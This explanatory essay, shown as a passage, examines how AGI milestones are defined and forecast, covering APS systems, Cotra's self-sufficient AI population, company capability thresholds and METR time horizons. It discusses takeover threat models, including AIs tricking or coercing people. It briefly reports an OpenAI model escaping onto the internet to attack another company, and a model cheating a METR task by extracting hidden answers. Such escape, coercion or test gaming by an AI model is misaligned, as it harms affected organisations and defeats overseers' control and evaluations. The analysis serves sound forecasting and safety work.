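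Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, does this when it looks ahead for moves that lead to a win. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it chooses its output to promote an objective. Carlsmith requires only that treating the AI as a planner predicts its behavior well, so the AI needn't contain an explicitly written goal.

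An AI is strategically aware if its model of the world is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. It could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use these predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

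Carlsmith chose these properties over general intelligence because the danger doesn't require an AI that can do everything. An AI that excelled at strategy and hacking could threaten humanity even if it was bad at nursing. He also found that people used "AGI" loosely, sometimes to mean little more than "the big AI thing". Transformative AI (TAI) has a different problem, because AI disempowering humanity would itself be a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. A forecast of TAI is therefore partly a forecast of the catastrophe rather than of its cause.

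APS systems could arrive before or after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey milestone that covers every task, so the ordering rule doesn't determine which date should come first. APS systems could come earlier because they need to excel at only some tasks. But Carlsmith thought companies might automate a great deal of work with systems that don't plan or understand power, which could delay APS systems.

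He gave a 65 percent chance that APS systems would become possible and affordable before 2070. He put the chance of the whole chain of events leading to catastrophe at about 5 percent, which implies roughly a one in 13 chance of catastrophe if such systems become feasible. A year later he raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent.

This difference arises partly because Carlsmith deliberately defined APS systems broadly enough to include some that might not be very threatening. He doubted that any capability threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for danger. The threshold is also imprecise, because the tasks that bring power change with technology and society. A date for APS systems is best read as an estimate of when this kind of danger could begin.

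### The point of no return

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, starts from what people can still do about the danger. He defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could be years before any AI controls a government or an army, and he gives three examples:

- A company has a superhuman AI confined in its laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them of the risk.
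- Weak, narrow AIs spread through the economy and improve faster than safety techniques do. They make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development.
- AI is very good only at persuasion, and it has damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects won't take the risk seriously.

The first example involves AI beyond human level and the third involves AI that is far from general, so even a perfect forecast of AGI would not give the date of the point of no return.

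Kokotajlo wrote partly for people planning careers. A student who starts six years of training in 2026 will finish in 2032. If the student expects AGI in 2033, that leaves a year to spare, but it is two years too late if the point of no return comes in 2030.

Kokotajlo made a related argument in 2020 and later reaffirmed it. He wrote that the point of no return would probably come before growth in world output accelerates, so he opposed growth-based definitions of timelines or takeoff speeds, such as Christiano's test.

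The point of no return is closely related to what people planning safety work need to know, but it's very hard to forecast. It depends on laws, companies and public opinion as well as on AI, so the same technology would leave more time in a country that could regulate it quickly. It may also differ from person to person, since a head of government might still have influence when a researcher has none. Nobody could reliably resolve a forecast of it, because that would mean knowing that every remaining effort would fail. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose influence gradually over several years, which would leave no single date to predict, and that the process may already have begun.

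### A self-sufficient AI population

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone that is easier to picture, a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, plus the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs might fit more copies onto existing chips by improving their software. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make chips, build data centers, find new sources of energy and repair everything that wore out.

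Ajeya Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its power supply and stop running. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036.

Cotra's definition requires deployment as well as ability. If AI could run every power plant but people still did the physical work, the necessary robots might not exist when the people died, so AI would not have reached the milestone. She considers this requirement an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future, and a forecast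 of this milestone makes that disagreement clear, whereas phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" can hide it.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, shows how large that disagreement can be. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's median forecast for the milestone is 50 years away. He gives it a less than 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. Yet Cotra notes that he had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. They disagree mainly about robots. Lee thinks robots lack good hands, break down too often and will take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to mass use. He also points out that chip factories rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is the AI that controls them, and that very capable AI might bypass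 robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines.

The number of robots needed explains only a little of the 40-year gap between Cotra's and Lee's dates. Cotra speaks of needing millions of robots and Lee of 100 million to a billion. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, double production every year, and none wears out. The total would pass 10 million after ten years, 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, so Lee's higher requirement adds perhaps four to seven years. Most of the gap must come from Lee's doubts that useful, durable robots will appear soon and that production will keep growing this fast.

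Cotra admits that takeover could come before self-sufficiency. AIs might trick or force people into building what they need, or might control the world while people continued to do the physical work. She considered directly forecasting AIs' ability to take over, but found it too unclear what would count as "takeover". Instead, she suggests tracking how many people the AIs still depend on, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

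Lee agrees that this weaker milestone could come much earlier. He thinks an AI might be able to run a whole society, by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he expects the AI would still need tens of millions of people.

### Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies define dangerous capabilities to know when to add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. One common element is the capability threshold, a point at which a specific ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

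The table gives thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*. OpenAI restated its cybersecurity threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* discusses OpenAI's self-improvement threshold.

| Threshold | What the AI must be able to do |
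|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic: new types of weapon | Replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| Anthropic: sabotage | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
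| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or attack such targets in new ways given only a goal |
| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models five times as fast for several months |

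An AI could reach most of these thresholds without being general. The sabotage threshold also depends on deployment, because it applies only to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore stay below it by restricting what its AI can access.

Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress and OpenAI's of fivefold speed are further apart than they look, because gains compound. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year of doubled progress brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). At OpenAI's fivefold speed, the same baseline would give a gain of about 59,000-fold (9<sup>5</sup>).

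For a doubling to meet Anthropic's threshold, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, though not all, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The research progress multiplier of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's work could therefore be enough. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes to the policy that readers could take an earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That might be a much easier standard to meet, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

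Reaching a threshold has different consequences at the two companies. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

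### A threshold that Anthropic reached by expectation

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

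A figure of 1.97 can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2, because the plausible range in METR's estimate for October is far wider than the gap between the two numbers. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the earlier judgment concerned only that model and the later one concerned the direction of the company's research. The policy lets Anthropic count either an observed or an expected doubling.

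This rule makes sense because test results show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over, so waiting for them could delay safeguards. But the rule makes the threshold itself a forecast, and November 10 is the date of Anthropic's announcement, not of an observed doubling. Outsiders can't check the forecast because the prospectus omits the names of the future models, the expected acceleration and its expected timing. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

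### The difficulty of observing danger in advance

A hacking threshold should be easier to check, because evaluators can give a model protected systems to attack. But experts disagreed about whether an OpenAI model that had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, had reached the Critical threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system.

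On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a different model, Astra. It tightened security before confirming that Astra had them. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Hacking is also on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power, so Astra may have the first of his three properties if it can outperform the best human hackers.

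A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" a danger doesn't have to wait for proof, but it may delay work and spend money over a danger that turns out not to exist. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

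The broader milestones are hard to test safely, because the most convincing test of whether AI could overpower humanity would be to let it try. Evaluators can test hacking or planning separately, but the results don't show what an AI would do with all its abilities outside the laboratory. Self-sufficiency is safer to check, because researchers could map the supply chain and count the people it still needs, but AI might take over before that count reaches zero.

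*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a substitute for OpenAI's threshold. Companies would halt when AI could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This would be easier to verify than a "generational" improvement, but it measures the length of tasks AI can complete rather than the harm it can do. An AI might be able to launch a devastating cyberattack while failing at two-month projects, or complete such projects without being especially dangerous.

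## Which humans, and at what reliability, cost and speed

A limit on AI that can do two-month tasks half the time depends on which people take two months to do them. A new hire might need that long for work that an experienced colleague finishes in three weeks. The success rate also matters, because an AI that completes half of its projects may be far from completing nearly all of them. Many milestone definitions omit at least one of the comparison group, success rate, cost and speed, and each can move a forecast by months or years.

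### The comparison class

In a hypothetical test, an AI looks for 100 errors hidden in a company's accounts. It finds 70, and its score rises by 6 a year.

| Whom the AI must match | Errors they find | When the AI matches them |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 10 | Already has |
| Typical accountant | 60 | Already has |
| Accountant at the 90th percentile | 78 | In 16 months |
| Best accountant in the world | 93 | In 3 years 10 months |
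| Two accountants at the 90th percentile, working together | 95 | In 4 years 2 months |

The last row assumes that the two accountants miss errors independently, so the second catches 78 percent of the 22 that the first missed. Under that assumption, even a very small team of good accountants can beat the best individual.

Which humans an AI is compared with matters most for specialist skills. Nearly all adults can follow a conversation or find a cup in a cluttered kitchen, so an AI that matches the typical adult at these tasks is close to matching the best. But the typical adult is so bad at accounting that beating them means little. This is why the percentiles in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI refer only to adults who have the relevant skill.

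Some definitions, including that of TED-AI, compare AI with the top experts in virtually every field, a standard that no person meets. Someone who enters a profession has on average a one in ten chance of reaching its top tenth. If ten professions drew on unrelated talents, the chance of reaching the top tenth in all of them would be one in ten billion, in a world of about eight billion people. Overlapping talents improve the odds, but training for ten professions would take most of a working life. No one can even match the typical worker in every job, since nobody is a competent surgeon, airline pilot, patent lawyer and Thai translator. An AI could therefore have broader skills than anyone who has ever lived and still not be "human-level" by a definition that covers every job.

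### Uneven abilities

AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so "human-level" could describe its average ability, its ability at most tasks or its weakest ability. By the time its weakest ability reaches human level, its other abilities may be far above that level.

Even the ranking of two AIs can depend on the field. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it at software engineering by 167 to 164.

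METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. Most of METR's tasks involve software, but *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of work, such as driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential growth there, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an AI's horizon doubles every seven months in two fields but is 100 times shorter in one, the AI is 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years, behind in that field.

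Judgment seems to be one of AI models' weaker areas. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the best newer models had improved at designing evaluations within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Models probably lag in judgment partly because developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which is hard to do when nobody will know for months whether an answer was good.

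AI also does better on tests than on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's equivalent. Part of this gap may come from his method, which infers METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch index. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, so the direction of the gap is fairly certain.

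### How METR times tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. METR pays people to attempt each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, because 2 × 8 = 4 × 4.

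METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its task lengths on professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need much less time.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 of them took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. A later METR analysis found that about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could take only four.

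The choice of human testers also affects the measured time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between one tester and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The estimated speed of progress would hardly change, because the error affects old and new models alike. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach a given task length by about five months.

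METR averages only the times of people who finished a task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also compares models with METR's human testers, some of whom failed. Requiring AI to complete every eight-hour task therefore sets a higher standard than METR's professionals met.

### Why the 50 and 80 percent horizons differ

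Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *h* is the 50 percent horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2. The Greek letter β (beta) measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The 80 percent horizon is then

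*h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful example because METR (2026) analyzed its results in detail. Its 50 percent horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. If the curve were steeper, with a β of 3, the 80 percent horizon would be more than seven and a half hours. This table extends the fitted curve to stricter success rates.

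| Required success rate | Task length for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last few rows are calculated from the formula, not measured. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives figures of 12 hours and 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. These match METR's results for Opus 4.6, so the article probably attributes them to the wrong model.

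The tenfold gap between the two horizons equals 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every 131 days, a forecaster who requires 80 percent success will expect AI to reach a given task length about 14 months later than one who accepts 50 percent. If they double every seven months, the long-run rate since 2019, the delay is almost two years.

Part of the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons comes from the shape of the curve METR fits. Models sometimes fail tasks that should take a person a few minutes, and METR's formula can fit these failures only with a flatter curve, which moves the two horizons further apart. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 80 percent horizon rose to more than 2 hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's results. The gap shrank from tenfold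 to less than fivefold.

The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to about 7 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its task collection couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that the best models failed.

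The same proportional increase in task length may not always be equally hard for AI to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend from early models may underestimate the difficulty of later increases.

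An AI's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50 percent horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those, but repeated attempts would not help with the tasks it always failed.

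METR also has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) reported in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An employer would normally count such an attempt as a failure, even if the answer was correct.

### Reliability over many steps

A small error rate can ruin a long task. If a project has 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, and any mistake makes the whole project fail, the chance of finishing it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000.

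This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. An AI that makes a mistake at 1 percent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten has an effective success rate of 99.9 percent per step, so it finishes the 100-step project 90 percent of the time. Getting better at correcting its own mistakes could therefore lengthen an AI's horizon as much as making fewer of them.

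If models failed only because they made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, the 80 percent horizon would be 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be almost four hours, but METR's curve gives 70 minutes. Some short tasks must therefore be hard for reasons other than their length, as the third of its tasks that GPT-5 always failed also suggests.

### Cost

HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers. A definition with no cost condition can give a much earlier date. Suppose an AI can do a $100 job but costs $5,000 to run. If the computing cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the AI will match the human price in 2.8 years. Under a rule like the one for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which lets AI cost up to five times as much as a person, it will qualify in 1.7 years.

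The price of using AI models has fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (chunks of text) for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $2.50 for the more capable GPT-4o in August 2024. But newer models often write out far more reasoning before they answer, so the cost of a task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token.

ARC Prize reported that testing GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle games at the highest reasoning setting cost $26,098 with the weaker harness, the software around the model, and $17,332 with the stronger one, a third less. Even the cheaper run was expensive compared with people. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so $17,332 would pay for nearly a thousand completed games, many more than the test contains. ARC Prize also calculated a human cost that counts only the electricity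 equivalent of a player's brain, which came to less than a tenth of a cent per game. For a milestone about employment, the wage is the right comparison because it is what an employer would have to pay.

An hourly rate can also be misleading. In September 2026 the newsletter Latent.Space described Astra as an AI engineer that anyone could hire for less than $6 an hour. How much that saves compared with hiring a person depends on how much usable work Astra produces in an hour and on who checks it.

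Suppose a person can do a job for $100. An AI attempt costs $10, checking it costs $60, and if the AI fails, the person does the whole job after all. With a 50 percent success rate, the average cost is 10 + 60 + 50 = $120, so the employer is better off without AI. With an 80 percent success rate, it is 10 + 60 + 20 = $90. If the AI were free but still succeeded only 50 percent of the time, the average cost would be $110. For work that is expensive to check, better reliability may therefore make AI cheaper than people sooner than lower AI prices would.

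### Speed

A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. Speed varies by type of work, though. OpenAI reports that in simulated runs of OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those times compare two AIs, so they don't show whether either is faster than a person.

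Some work has a minimum speed. An AI that translates as well as the best interpreter but takes ten seconds per sentence can replace book translators, though not interpreters at a live debate. For other work that can be divided into parts, a company can make up for a slow AI by running many copies. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them in an hour. Debugging a complex system is different, since each repair can reveal a problem that nobody could have worked on earlier. Running many slow copies therefore can't replace a fast AI for a milestone that involves long projects of this kind.

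### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists its properties, which unusually include quantity and speed as well as skill.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires it to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. An AI that only matches typical professionals would not qualify, and neither would any real laureate, because the standard covers many fields at once. Because the definition says "most", the AI can be weak in a few fields, but Amodei doesn't say how many.

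Amodei requires the AI to have the expertise of an excellent adviser and to be able to use everything a person working remotely has, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It doesn't need a body, but it can control laboratory equipment or robots through a computer.

Amodei's definition also requires the AI to work autonomously on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary as a good employee would. This excludes an AI that can answer any question but needs someone to plan its work. Amodei doesn't specify a success rate, which affects when an AI would meet this requirement. If the trend since 2023 on METR's software tasks continues from Opus 4.6, the time horizon would reach one 40-hour week in September 2026 at 50 percent success, but not until December 2027 at 80 percent.

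Amodei requires that the computers used to train the AI be able to run millions of copies of it, which can work separately or together. A single Nobel-level AI that needed a whole data center would meet his conditions on expertise and autonomy, but it would add only one brilliant scientist to the world, not a country of them. This requirement is also the closest Amodei comes to a cost condition, since an AI that can run in millions of copies on existing machines can't be extremely expensive per copy, though he doesn't require it to be cheaper than a person.

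Finally, each copy must work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, a year of desk work takes less than four days. Amodei accepts that the physical world may slow the AI, for example while it waits for cells to grow. Speed therefore helps most in fields such as mathematics and software, where the AI rarely has to wait.

All the conditions for powerful AI must hold at once, so the date depends on when the last one is met. Huxiu reports that Amodei expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. By December 2026, AI had proved famous open conjectures, which meets the standard for mathematics, but METR's staff had only just begun to rate the best models' evaluation designs as borderline acceptable.

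## One model, a model with tools, or many systems together

Amodei counts millions of copies of a model as one "country of geniuses". Other definitions mention only "an AI" or "AI systems", so a forecaster has to decide how much technology the phrase covers. It could mean any of these:

- A bare model, which receives a question and returns an answer. ARC Prize tests models this way on the first two versions of ARC-AGI.
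- A model together with its harness.
- A company's whole set of models, including those it hasn't released.
- All deployed AI systems together, whichever company made them.

A model with a good harness can do whatever the bare model can, so it can't reach a milestone later than the bare model does. Likewise, a company's models together can't reach a milestone later than any one of them. But all deployed systems together could reach it later than a single model, because the most capable model may be unreleased.

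### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. One run scored 62.7 percent and cost about $26,000, and the other scored 99.9 percent and cost about $19,000. The scores differ mainly because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. During a game, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and summarize the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code or search the web, so the two setups differ in memory rather than in tools.

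| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Running Astra at lower reasoning effort cost more because it needed more actions to finish each game. Effort made a large difference with the standard harness but almost none with the adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none. This suggests a usable record of the game helped Astra more than long deliberation did.

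OpenAI had argued for its own setup in July, when the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

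OpenAI says these settings match how it trains its models and how people use them in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. ARC Prize aims to give AI and human players the same procedure. OpenAI's setup arguably fits that aim better than ARC Prize's own, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

ARC Prize told The Decoder that it uses a standard harness, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. If each company used its own harness, a higher score might reflect only better software around the model. A harness could also contain its programmers' knowledge of the games, which would defeat Chollet's purpose of measuring how well a system learns. OpenAI's two settings don't have that problem, since they would help with almost any long task.

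ARC Prize now reports both results and says that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter score is better evidence of what AI could do in September 2026. Many news reports, including one by TNW, mistakenly compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9 percent with Sol's standard score of 7.8 percent. The fair comparison uses Astra's standard score of 62.7 percent.

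The harness made a difference equal to roughly five weeks of progress. With the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose by 55 points in the eight weeks between Sol and Astra, or about a point a day. At that pace, the remaining 37 points would take 37 days. This estimate is rough because progress often slows near the top of a test. By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97 percent in ARC Prize's *Results*, but that list doesn't give the harness for each score, so it doesn't show when a model first passed 95 percent with the standard one.

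### Why forecasting questions require a single system

Metaculus's questions about AGI require one unified system to pass every test on a list. The tests cover only a sample of what people can do, but a single system that passes them all can probably do many other things too. A developer could instead write a separate program for each test and add a switch that selects the right one. That collection would also pass the tests, but this would be no evidence that it could do tasks that aren't on the list.

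The rule excludes such collections, so nobody can add one company's mathematics score to another's programming score. Metaculus wants an integrated system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress while it assembles a model. A language model that uses a calculator or a search engine could still qualify.

A unified system can still have specialized parts, though, as many neural networks do. In some, a small part of the network sends each input to the most suitable of many "expert" parts. It is more useful to ask whether the system can handle tasks its developer didn't prepare it for.

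### The Navier-Stokes proof

People making claims about AGI often credit one model with another's achievements. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that smooth motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time, or "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it.

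Days earlier, prominent executives had said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. But the proof came from agents running on an unreleased model more capable than Astra. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and Astra then spent 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check.

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a research association, points out that Astra doesn't necessarily have all the abilities that several systems have demonstrated between them. The same caution applies to the unreleased model. It probably has most of Astra's skills, but a proof about fluids doesn't show that it can do office work.

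Counting results from earlier models causes a similar problem. When the AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, its evidence for Turing's imitation game came from previous GPT models. Treating "GPT" as a single AI can therefore produce a longer list of achievements than any one model has. Combining results this way is legitimate if the milestone is what a company can do with all its models, but a milestone for one general system requires testing that system on everything.

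### Comprehensive AI services

Some researchers think it is a mistake to wait for a single general system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which general capability comes from many services that each perform one kind of task, such as translating text or designing machinery. The services are "comprehensive" because they cover an indefinitely broad range of tasks, including developing new services.

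Drexler describes how such a collection could handle an unfamiliar request. It would first look for an existing service that suits the task. If none did, an automated training process would build one, using data and computing time. If that failed too, research services that are slower and use more resources would search for a new design.

Drexler concluded that broad, integrated services of this kind would already be general AI, since they could learn and apply as wide a range of skills as any AGI, and that they would not have to be a single agent with its own goals. A translation service might need enormous knowledge of history and psychology but would use all its computation to translate the text it received. Drexler expected high-level services to come before AGI agents and saw little extra value in building such agents. Someone who agrees with him could give an early date for AGI as a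 collection of services and a much later date, or none at all, for AGI as a single agent.

Most definitions leave out how long a system may prepare for a task, and the date when Drexler's collection of services can do "any task" depends on that limit. A person can start an unfamiliar task at once, but the collection might first need weeks to train a new service.

AI has developed only partly as Drexler described. Astra and its competitors are far broader than the translation and image-recognition services he used as examples, so one model often does the work of many services. But companies also run these broad models in large groups, as OpenAI did for the Navier-Stokes problem.

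### AGI as a network of agents

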